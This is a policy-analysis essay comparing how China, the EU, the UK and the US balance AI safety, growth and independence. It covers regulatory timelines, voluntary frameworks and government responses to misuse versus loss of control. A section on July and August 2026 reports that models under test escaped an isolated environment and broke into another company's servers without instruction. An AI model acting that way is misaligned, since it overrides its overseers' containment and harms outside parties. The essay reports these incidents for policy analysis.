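Chinese officials have often been more specific about danger when speaking to foreigners. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos of a "gray rhino," an obvious and serious threat that people ignore. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes the warning in a collection of Chinese statements. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

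Ding said a gray rhino, meaning an obvious but neglected danger, would appear if "reckless competition among countries" continued, and he offered to discuss "robust rules" within the United Nations. These statements did not commit China to anything, and a government that was behind in AI and only wanted the leader to slow down could have said the same.

Xi went further in his July 2026 keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and said AI must always remain under human control. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, is harder to mistake for ordinary cybersecurity than *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

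Arcesati adds that Xi had already warned about new technologies in general at a Politburo session in January 2026. The official Xinhua summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), includes only a call to "balance development and security" and guard against "related risks." This was the version Chinese readers saw first, and it left out anything Xi may have said about losing control.

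China's policy documents for domestic officials are mostly about industry. In the AI and manufacturing plan of January 2026, ministries want to see three to five general-purpose models used in factories and to select 1,000 companies as examples for others. The passage on these goals has one phrase about safety, which promises better "safety and security governance". The AI chapters of the Five-Year Plan require more work on algorithm registration, security assessments and managing risk throughout a system's life. They name deepfakes, data misuse and privacy breaches as harms, but not loss of control over AI.

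*Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, shows a similar emphasis. Loke points to several of its articles that treat open-source AI as central to China's strength. The day before Xi's keynote, the journal also carried an essay on keeping humans in control. Arcesati says the essay's idea of control was broader than the usual Western one and included preserving people's judgment and power. By that definition, people could lose control by relying on AI too much, even if no AI system ever escaped.

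Xi has also stressed AI risks to domestic audiences, so the contrast between foreign and domestic messages is only partial. He called the risks "unprecedented" before the Politburo, with no foreign audience present, though he knew Xinhua would publish a summary. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that no Chinese leader had used the word for AI risks before, and that high-level documents usually give safety a sentence or two rather than a whole paragraph. Xi also gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days before the Shanghai keynote, according to Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group. The keynote was for both foreign and domestic audiences.

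China's policy on open-source AI is better evidence of its priorities than the wording of its documents, because it requires a choice between spreading Chinese models and keeping the ability to withdraw them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, nobody can recall them. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes in DigiChina that releasing models this way becomes more dangerous as they grow more powerful, yet Xi renewed China's commitment to open source in the keynote. He had a good commercial and diplomatic reason, since foreign developers who build on free Chinese models may come to depend on them. At least in July 2026, that advantage seemed to matter more to him than the ability to withdraw a dangerous model.

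His government may be reconsidering. The same month, news organizations reported that Chinese authorities were thinking about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Arcesati can't tell whether the authorities feared dangerous AI or just wanted to stop know-how from leaking abroad. If they kept releasing models freely inside China, concern about leaks would be the more likely motive.

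### Sincere concern, diplomacy or a few experts

MIRI takes its collection as proof that Chinese officials and prominent scientists want to coordinate on AI. Besides Xi and Ding, it quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to stop it. Andrew Yao, who has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people." Yi Zeng, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. He had also signed a call by Western campaigners to pause the largest AI experiments.

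These statements, especially Yao's and Zeng's, are hard to dismiss as a diplomatic script. But MIRI was looking for promising signals, so its list doesn't show how often Chinese officials talk about catastrophe compared with growth. Several of the official quotations call only for "governance," which might include anything from sharing technical standards to a halt. The nonofficial quotations all come from four people: Yao, Zeng and the policy scholars Xue Lan and Xiao Qian.

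Yao, Zeng and Xue are also leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its organizers launched it in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, and they call it China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, finds that many of the association's experts seem genuinely worried about catastrophe. The group grew out of a few Chinese scientists' concerns in the late 2010s and gained standing after Chinese experts attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain.

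Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably supported the association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. When they wrote, the association's main job was to represent China abroad, and unlike the British and American institutes, it didn't test models itself. It is a coalition of existing institutions, with its address and telephone number at Tsinghua University. One member, a center under the industry ministry, has done little work on AI, and they suggest it may be there to advocate for development. The association's English name puts "Safety" before "Development," while its Chinese name puts development first and calls the body a research network.

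A small group of experts can still influence a government. Xue advises the State Council, and new ideas often reach Chinese leaders through academics. Singer and colleagues think Xi's remarks in April 2025 may reflect the group's influence. Wagner and Zhou are more cautious, noting that Xi named no technology and described no disaster. They find it plausible but unconfirmed that the Politburo discussed the most advanced systems. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018. The summary didn't mention large language models, and the invited lecturer was an older machine-learning researcher who specialized in computer vision.

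Two contributors to Asia Society's report left the 2026 conference with different impressions. Alvin Wang Graylin found that leading Chinese developers generally treated safety as a legal obligation, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Triolo saw a major change since 2025 and thought foreigners should now take China's safety community seriously. He cited the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own models and has developed extensive methods for testing other models.

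Graylin and Triolo may both be right, because Graylin was describing companies and regulators, and Triolo mostly research institutes. Triolo also found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory could demand a company's model before release or that its results affected official approval. China's AI Safety Governance Framework also covers loss of control, but it is voluntary guidance. None of these texts requires a developer to hold back a model if Chinese researchers find a catastrophic risk.

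Lu of Eurasia Group offers another explanation for the recent change in tone. When Chinese models were well behind the most advanced systems, leaders could treat the dangers of those systems as a distant problem. As the gap narrowed, leaders had more reason both to take the dangers seriously and to reassure foreign customers. She leaves open which motive matters more. A change that serves both purposes will probably last longer than one that depends on concern about the dangers alone, but officials acting mainly to reassure customers might take only the measures that customers can see.

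### Low interest in AGI and the shortage of chips

In June 2026 Lu Chuanying wrote that China's strategy documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. Three months earlier, Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) had called the new plan the first consequential national policy document to mention it. Translation may again explain the disagreement. The plan encourages "exploring pathways towards general AI," and Costigan explains in DigiChina that the Chinese term translates as "general-purpose" AI. That term emphasizes the system's range of uses, while American definitions emphasize humanlike intelligence. The phrase is one item in a long list, and the government's annual work report for 2026 leaves it out.

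Beijing could be holding back on AGI because it prefers other goals. It could also be skeptical of AGI, since The Wire China reported doubts among government advisers. Or Chinese leaders might want to pursue AGI but lack the chips.

The dates suggest that China's preference for useful applications is real and not only a response to US chip controls. The 2017 plan already combined research with industrial use, and in 2020 Xi told scientists to let economic needs guide their priorities. The United States didn't impose its sweeping controls on advanced chips until October 2022. Loke also notes that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 didn't change the strategy, though it might have tempted leaders to back a leading company in pursuing AGI.

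But chip shortages shape the details. Schaefer reads much of the Five-Year Plan as an effort to get more out of the hardware China already has, by sending work to underused data centers and stopping local governments from building wasteful ones. The plan also calls for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Such clusters can serve millions of ordinary users, but developers also need them to train the most capable models, so leaders seem to want to keep that option open. Chinese practitioners told Asia Society that they still train their best models largely on advanced Nvidia chips, which they reach through partners outside China.

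Beijing has emphasized adoption since before the controls, so a chip shortage can't explain that emphasis, but it may explain why Beijing hasn't pursued AGI as well. A larger supply of chips would help show whether the reason is the shortage or a preference for adoption. Huawei planned to release the full version of its Atlas 950, which links up to 8,192 AI chips into one system, in the last quarter of 2026, and Triolo expects Chinese production to keep growing. If officials spread the additional computing power among factories, hospitals and small companies, that would suggest they prefer adoption. If they concentrate it in one or two laboratories, the shortage was probably why they were modest about AGI earlier.

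## How Europe weighs protection, growth and independence

On July 27, 2026, a new European Union law took effect that gave companies another sixteen months to comply with the EU's rules on AI in hiring, exams and lending. The rules had been due to apply six days later. The EU had passed them to protect people, but its lawmakers now judged that enforcing them on time would cost too much. Few American or Chinese decisions show as directly how much a government will give up for caution. Only the EU made this choice, however. The United Kingdom has no comparable law to postpone, and France, though bound by EU law, fought parts of the original law before it passed.

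### From the AI Act to the AI Continent

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates AI according to how it is used. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, where an error could deprive someone of a job or a loan, or harm their health. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. None of the American strategy documents gave officials comparable power over private models.

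The Act's official purpose, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) repeats, begins with improving the EU's internal market and promoting the use of trustworthy AI, followed by protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The market comes first because lawmakers relied on an article of the EU treaty that lets them harmonize national rules for the sake of the internal market, so they had to present the Act as a market measure. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page, which needs no such justification, mentions the risks of AI first and a leading global role for Europe second.

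The Act governs what companies sell and use in Europe. It exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, as well as AI used only for military or national security purposes. An American company could train a dangerous model in Texas and still comply fully, as long as it never offered the model to Europeans. The Act is therefore good evidence that the EU will make sacrifices for protection at home, but little evidence of whether it wants the United States and China to stop developing more capable systems.

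By April 2025 the Commission was mainly talking about growth. Its AI Continent Action Plan aimed to make Europe a global leader in AI through more computing power, better data, training and wider adoption. The plan included "gigafactories," computing centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It treated the AI Act largely as a law companies needed help complying with. Two months earlier, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had told a summit in Paris that "global leadership is still up for grabs." The change owed a lot to Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness argued that computing and AI would drive long-term growth and eventually raise living standards, according to the European Parliament's briefing for legislators, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

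In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus," a set of bills amending several digital laws. Companies that use AI to analyze CVs, evaluate school exams or assess loan applications would get until December 2027 to comply with the full rules, Euronews (2025) reported. Negotiators had hoped to settle the AI part in late April 2026 but disagreed about products that EU safety law already covers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

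| Rule | Before | After the 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, exams and loans | From August 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From August 2, 2027 | From August 2, 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From August 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it is sufficient | Companies must take steps to support it |
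| AI in machinery | AI Act | Machinery rules, with equivalent AI requirements due by August 2028 |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2, 2026 |
| Most powerful general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025 | Duties kept |

The final law is somewhat stricter than the Commission's proposal. The Commission wanted to let developers skip registering systems in sensitive fields that they judge not to be high-risk. Legislators kept the requirement but shortened the form. They also kept a weaker version of companies' duty to train their staff, which the Commission had wanted to shift to governments. They gave the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, more authority over products built on those models.

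### What the delay shows about the price of protection

Lawmakers explained the delay by noting that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were unfinished, and that many countries had not set up the authorities that would check compliance. They wrote that keeping the original date risked a large increase in costs that the benefits of starting on time did not justify.

That explanation is credible, but lawmakers could have kept new high-risk systems off the market until the standards were ready. That would have delayed developers but kept job applicants protected. Lawmakers instead let companies sell the systems without the duties, putting adoption ahead of protection for a limited time.

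Some effects of the delay will also outlast it. If a developer first sells a CV-screening system to private employers in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model after the deadline without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The sixteen-month delay could therefore mean years of exemption for products that change little, though most AI products change often.

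However, the EU has not abandoned the duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a legal critique that accuses the Act of overregulation, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels only bought time. If she is right, European companies will still face nearly the full burden, just later. A second postponement in 2027 would be much stronger evidence that the EU finds the duties too burdensome. Lawmakers also added a restriction where they saw an urgent harm, using a bill meant to lighten the rules to ban "nudification" apps.

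American pressure might also explain the delay, but not very well. The Parliament's briefing notes that Washington has pushed the EU to weaken its digital rules, so the delay might show what Europeans will give up for good relations with the United States. But the EU kept the duties that bear most directly on American companies, those on the most powerful models.

### Independence as an aim of its own

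European leaders also want technological sovereignty, the ability to build and run key technology without depending on foreign suppliers. The *2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2025) described a fight for "a free and independent Europe," and the *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026) again made an independent Europe the central theme.

On June 3, 2026, the Commission proposed a package on chips, cloud computing and AI. ABC News' *European Union launches tech sovereignty initiative to boost chips, cloud and AI* (2026) describes it as a push against reliance on American and Asian companies. The package includes the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would address a shortage of computing capacity and dependence on foreign cloud providers, which rent out computing power and software over the internet. American firms dominate almost every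 major layer of the software that Europeans use, according to the Parliament's briefing.

Nine days later, the American government's order against two of Anthropic's most powerful models cut off users in Europe too, which showed Europeans what this dependence could mean. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technological sovereignty, said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty," according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks the cutoff made Europe want its own AI more. The cutoff can't have caused the June package, which came first.

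The Commission's complaint is informative because Washington had justified the order on national security grounds. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported that European officials objected to unequal treatment. They did not dispute that governments should deal with dangerous models, but they did not welcome temporarily losing access to two of them. They wanted Europeans to have access on the same terms as other partners and, eventually, not to need American permission.

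The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act shows that Europe wants more independence, but not yet how much it would give up to get it. Public agencies would have to give up American services that are often better or cheaper, and the law may not make them do so. Warso and Irion examined the proposal's four levels of assurance for cloud services in Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026). They concluded that it treats dependence mainly as a matter of information security and is "likely to preserve the status quo." Other critics, mostly from outside the EU, call the proposal discriminatory. It was not yet law in November 2026, when Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported that members of the Parliament were still pressing for less dependence.

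### The United Kingdom's change of emphasis

In October 2023, a week before he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned that in extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely." No other leader of a large country was talking about catastrophe so bluntly. His government set up an institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models.

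But Sunak also said in that speech that the UK would not "rush to regulate," and his government had already chosen to rely on existing regulators. Earlier that year he had said he wanted the UK to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. Hosting international safety discussions brings the country prestige and perhaps investment, and it didn't require him to restrict any British company.

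The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 responds to a different fear, that the UK could fall behind the United States and China. Keir Starmer's government commissioned it from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organize the Bletchley summit. Clifford made 50 recommendations, and the government backed all of them. They included at least twenty times as much public computing capacity by 2030, zones where data centers can get planning permission and power more easily, and support for British AI companies in important parts of the industry. Clifford also wanted regulators to report every year on how they had helped AI produce innovation and growth. He recommended continued support for the testing institute, so safety remained a government aim, but now as one part of a plan for growth.

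Later decisions mostly went the same way. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 its government had not introduced a bill. In October 2025 the government proposed an "AI Growth Lab," where companies could try out products while regulators temporarily relaxed some rules. It had also signed a technology agreement with the United States in September, alongside large investments by American companies, but in December news organizations reported that Washington had suspended the agreement because of trade disputes.

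The British reversal was mainly a change in what ministers talked about and which officials had the prime minister's attention. Neither Sunak nor Starmer made a developer hold back a model, and Clifford worked on both the summit and the plan. Still, the reversal suggests that the concern of 2023 was not strong enough to make a new government accept slower growth. British ministers also seem more relaxed than French ministers about relying on American companies, although they too want some capacity of their own.

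### France and the wish for its own developers

France had an interest in protecting Mistral AI, which three French researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded in Paris in April 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. In November of that year, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of detailed binding rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, had campaigned against strict rules. The three governments failed to prevent binding rules but won concessions, including lighter duties for most open-source models.

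President Emmanuel Macron was unhappy even with the compromise. A few days after negotiators agreed on it, he warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He was concerned more about Europe's competitive position than about AI's dangers. If strict rules discouraged European developers, Europeans would still use powerful AI but would buy it from the United States or China.

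Macron argued for the same idea at the Paris summit in February 2025. He replaced "safety" in the summit's title with "action," announced 109 billion euros of mostly private investment in French AI, and promoted France's nuclear power stations as a source of electricity for data centers. He said Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world" and simplify its rules. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap, capable model a few weeks earlier, which made it easier to believe that a latecomer could catch up.

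France has pursued independence selectively. Much of the promised money came from the United Arab Emirates and Canada. Mistral partnered with Microsoft in February 2024, which embarrassed officials who had defended the company as a European alternative to American ones. Mistral later planned a computing center in France that would use thousands of Nvidia chips. France seems to want enough capacity that neither Washington nor Beijing could shut it out, which is a more modest goal than doing without foreign technology.

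### Whether Europe is cautious because it is behind

Many Americans and Chinese suspect that Europeans favor limits on AI because Europe has few leading developers to limit. A small calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose Europe had the values of the relaxed government in the earlier example, which put a lead at 100 and mutual restraint at 60, and that it valued an American or Chinese victory at 50. If everyone raced and Europe had a one-in-ten chance of gaining the lead, racing would be worth 55 on average (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50). Europe would then prefer restraint even if there were no risk of catastrophe, so we could not infer from a European call for restraint how much Europeans feared AI.

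Some of the evidence fits this argument. France became one of the least cautious countries in the EU once it had a promising developer. Von der Leyen's speeches also changed as the argument predicts. In February 2025 she thought Europe could still lead. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in September 2026 she said Europeans "do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to gain the most from it. In the same speech she called for Europe to "pace the frontier," four days after Amodei used the phrase.

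Von der Leyen's offer committed Europe to very little. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a meeting with the main AI companies to discuss how Europe can support the industry's own efforts to slow down, and more work with partners on testing and verification. Members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), and sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe. However, Amodei's warning about dangerous AI agents had just become public. Von der Leyen may have changed her mind about the danger, Europe's chances, or both.

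The AI Act is much harder to explain this way. Its high-risk duties apply to banks and to manufacturers of lifts and medical equipment, industries in which Europe is strong. The Commission proposed these duties in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, in a draft that barely mentioned general-purpose models. If it had wanted to burden foreign companies and spare European ones, it would have focused on those models instead of these industries. The EU had also adopted demanding rules on chemicals in 2006, when its own chemical industry was among the largest in the world.

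European companies acted as if the rules would hurt them. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, including some from Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed a letter warning that the draft Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral and the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be "no pause," but less than five months later the Commission proposed pausing the high-risk rules.

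Companies have reason to exaggerate such costs and to keep complaining in public after winning a concession. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that businesses still called the EU's wider simplification campaign too slow and complicated in July 2026. Richard Longden of the chemicals company INEOS said the EU was "hardwired" to create rules. But a letter signed by ASML and Airbus, both European, counts against the view that the Act was a way to handicap American companies.

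The 2026 revision is the strongest evidence for the suspicion that Europe's AI rules favour its own industry. Lawmakers postponed the duties that weighed on European industry and kept those on the most powerful models, which are mostly American and Chinese. They may also have had a practical reason, because the postponed duties depended on unfinished standards, while developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice to follow. Both explanations may be true, since complaints from European industries also gave lawmakers a motive to delay.

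The UK also weakens the argument. It too has fallen behind the United States, and its best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, belongs to Google, yet its governments have moved toward growth. Being behind can also make a government hurry, as the laggard sometimes does in the model by Roussel and colleagues. So being behind doesn't predict caution by itself. It probably explains why von der Leyen could call for slower progress at the frontier with so little political risk, but it explains much less about why the EU made its own banks and manufacturers pay for protection.

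### What Europe could change in a US-China agreement

The United States and China could agree on limits on AI without any European government. Europeans could still make an agreement easier to enforce or easier to evade, depending on whether they put protection, growth or independence first.

The EU's most obvious asset is its market of about 450 million people. Because the AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell there, the EU could require every developer to prove that it complies with a joint American and Chinese limit. A company might instead withhold its models from Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, and the June 2026 cutoff showed that Washington can also block European access to models. Market access also gives the EU little leverage over models that companies or armed forces keep for their own use.

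Chipmaking equipment could reach those projects too. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Only a few hundred exist, each about the size of a bus, so inspectors could count them much more easily than chips. ASML's delivery and maintenance records could help both governments estimate how many advanced chips the other side can produce. But the Dutch government, not Brussels, issues the export licenses, and ASML relies on American parts, which gives Washington influence over both. ASML also became Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025, so it has a direct interest in European AI growth.

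Including Europe in the negotiations would be harder to arrange. The Commission can speak for the EU on market rules, but member states keep control of national security, and the UK, which has experienced model testers, is outside the EU. If Europeans stayed out of an agreement, developers might move the training runs it forbids to the large computing centers that France, the UK and others are trying to attract.

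Europe's wish for independence could work against restraint in AI. France refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, even though the treaty would have recognized it as a nuclear power, because it distrusted an arrangement designed by the United States and the Soviet Union. It might react similarly to an AI agreement that let the United States and China keep their lead and control who else could buy advanced chips. France would find it easier to accept a common limit on model capability, since the leading developers would have to stop there while the French company Mistral could continue to catch up.

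## Why governments act on misuse more than on loss of control

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce large-scale risks, whether a criminal uses a model as a weapon or the model acts on its own. The United States, China and the UK have done much more about misuse, meaning harm done by people who use AI as a tool, than about loss of control, meaning AI systems acting outside human control in ways that people cannot correct in time. Their leaders may care too little about catastrophe to pay to prevent one, or they may find some catastrophes plausible and doubt others.

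### What each government has done

| | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Binding: hacking laws, orders to agencies to protect networks. Voluntary: early government access to models | Binding: bans on the weapons. Stated: wider screening of DNA orders | Binding: research by national security agencies, duties on developers in California. Voluntary: September 2026 accord |
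| China | Binding: Cybersecurity Law. Voluntary: Framework 2.0 | Binding: Biosecurity Law. Voluntary: Framework 2.0 | Voluntary: Framework 2.0. Stated: Xi's 2026 keynote |
| EU | Binding: AI Act, cybersecurity laws. Voluntary: code of practice | Binding: AI Act. Voluntary: code of practice |
| UK | Binding: Computer Misuse Act. Voluntary: model tests | Binding: bans on the weapons. Voluntary: DNA screening guidance, model tests | Voluntary: model tests, research grants |

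The table exaggerates the difference somewhat. Most of the laws against misuse are older than modern AI and restrict hackers and weapon makers, not AI developers. British hackers break the Computer Misuse Act of 1990 whether or not they use a chatbot. Neither the United States nor the UK has a national law written to stop a company from releasing a model that would help terrorists.

California's 2025 law on advanced models is the main American exception. It requires large developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control, and to report serious incidents to the state. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that New York has also passed a law, but that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

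The American and British testing institutes both changed their names in 2025. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, not bias or free speech. The institute's researchers on loss of control kept working on it, and in July the institute launched a fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

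The American change went further. In June the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and asked it to focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Biden had wanted the institute to test whether models could act maliciously on their own, but the department's announcement left that out. CAISI later asked for public comment on the security of AI agents. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) is a response from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. CAISI's work on agent security may cover some loss of control, though much of the field is about outsiders hijacking an agent.

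The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published by the Commission in July 2025, treats misuse and loss of control most evenly. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess four large-scale risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they find the risks acceptable, but they largely set their own thresholds. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, must show that it complies with the AI Act in some other way. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, so it has little enforcement record yet.

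A Chinese standards committee released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. The first version, a year earlier, had already warned that AI might one day seek power over people. The second makes preventing loss of control one of its governing principles and adds a warning that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework describes this spread of knowledge as *shikong*, the word Xi used for loss of control, so a search for the Chinese word also finds some fears of misuse.

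*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages. It left out international declarations to focus on what each side tells its own people. The documents overlapped at least moderately on every major risk except privacy. The two sides agreed most about ordinary faults, such as systems that are unreliable or give users too little information about how they work. On chemical, biological and nuclear weapons the overlap was "quite strong," although Americans raised the subject more often and Chinese drafters removed it from a later version of one safety standard. The Chinese documents showed some concern about models that copy themselves or evade human oversight, but the American documents discussed such models far more.

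The 44 documents were collected in April 2024, and 16 of them came from companies. Of the 189 American passages coded, 161 came from nine executive branch documents. Many of those 161 came from Biden's 2023 order, which has since been revoked. A new count might well find more about loss of control in Chinese government texts and less in American ones.

### The incidents of July and August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had left an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into another company's servers. Nobody had told them to attack that company. Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own the same month, and Meta followed in August. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, and that skeptics thought a company seeking investors had a motive to make its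 models sound dangerous. These were mild cases because people regained control, but they were real break-ins without a human attacker, and officials had to decide how to respond.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on August 4 that the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing how well models can hack. Trump's June order had required the framework within 60 days, by August 1, so officials would have produced it even without the incidents.

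Members of Congress responded more directly. Twenty-nine House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic to ask how the companies monitored their agents and to call for hearings (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*). In early September a Democrat and a Republican introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the federal standards agency publish guidelines for using agents securely. Washington had been slow to respond, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The bill mainly concerns organizations that deploy agents, but the July break-ins started in developers' own tests.

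The White House's main response was the accord that Trump and six companies signed on September 29. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and should make sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways," as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) paraphrases it. An internal team checks these controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and a board committee oversees both. The accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but it creates no legal duty.

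*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes this as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the incidents. Amodei called the accord "a start," while Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. By the end of September, none of the letters, bills and meetings had led to a binding federal rule. Two weeks before the accord, von der Leyen had offered to meet the companies, a response no stricter than Washington's.

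### Familiar agencies and a human culprit

Officials who worry about hacking or weapons can use existing laws and agencies. In the June order, the White House gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and told the agency that defends civilian networks to issue binding directives. No American agency has a comparable job for loss of control. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists gathered about 80 officials and experts in the Capitol, with funding from the Future of Life Institute. The federation's 2026 report, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks*, concluded that the government had no robust contingency plans for future systems that cause systemic risks.

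Chinese institutions also fit new dangers into existing categories. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a state-linked research academy tested models for knowledge of hazardous chemicals under the heading of "content security," which also covered gambling and pornography. That heading easily covers a chatbot that explains how to make a poison, but not a model that resists being shut down.

However, habit explains a slow start better than it explains years of voluntary measures. Governments can create an agency when they want one, as the UK did in 2023 with an institute that studied loss of control from the beginning. Governments also have long experience with accidents, and they ground aircraft and close reactors when they have to. Many of the safety rules in those industries followed disasters. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025) argues that waiting for a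 disaster with AI would be a mistake, because effective remedies take time to develop.

Officials may also find it easier to act when there is someone to blame. In his June order, Trump told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, pointed out in an article that a person who did what OpenAI's models did would have committed a felony. But the federal hacking law punishes intentional break-ins, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this one.

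The US government's behavior over the summer fits this explanation, since it responded more strongly to feared misuse than to an actual failure of control. In June it briefly banned two Anthropic models because users might have misused them. When models broke into outside systems in July and August, it ended up asking companies to police themselves.

Other differences between the cases may matter as much. Export control law let officials cut off foreign users, but they had no equivalent power over a badly contained test inside an American company. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. And banning a released model would have done little about tests run before release.

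### Acting alone and waiting for agreement

A country that fixes flaws in its software or screens orders for synthetic DNA is safer whatever its rivals do. Its leaders may see less benefit in keeping their own AI under control, since a rival's system could still escape. But that is a weak reason to do nothing. If two countries each had a 2 percent chance of losing control of a system that would harm both, the total risk would be about 4 percent, and either country could halve it by removing its own share. Misuse also crosses borders, since safeguards on American models don't protect Americans from a foreign model whose weights have been published.

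The United States could also require better containment of tests without waiting for China, and American companies would benefit immediately. The need for a partner explains much better why no government has limited development itself, since a country that stops alone falls behind.

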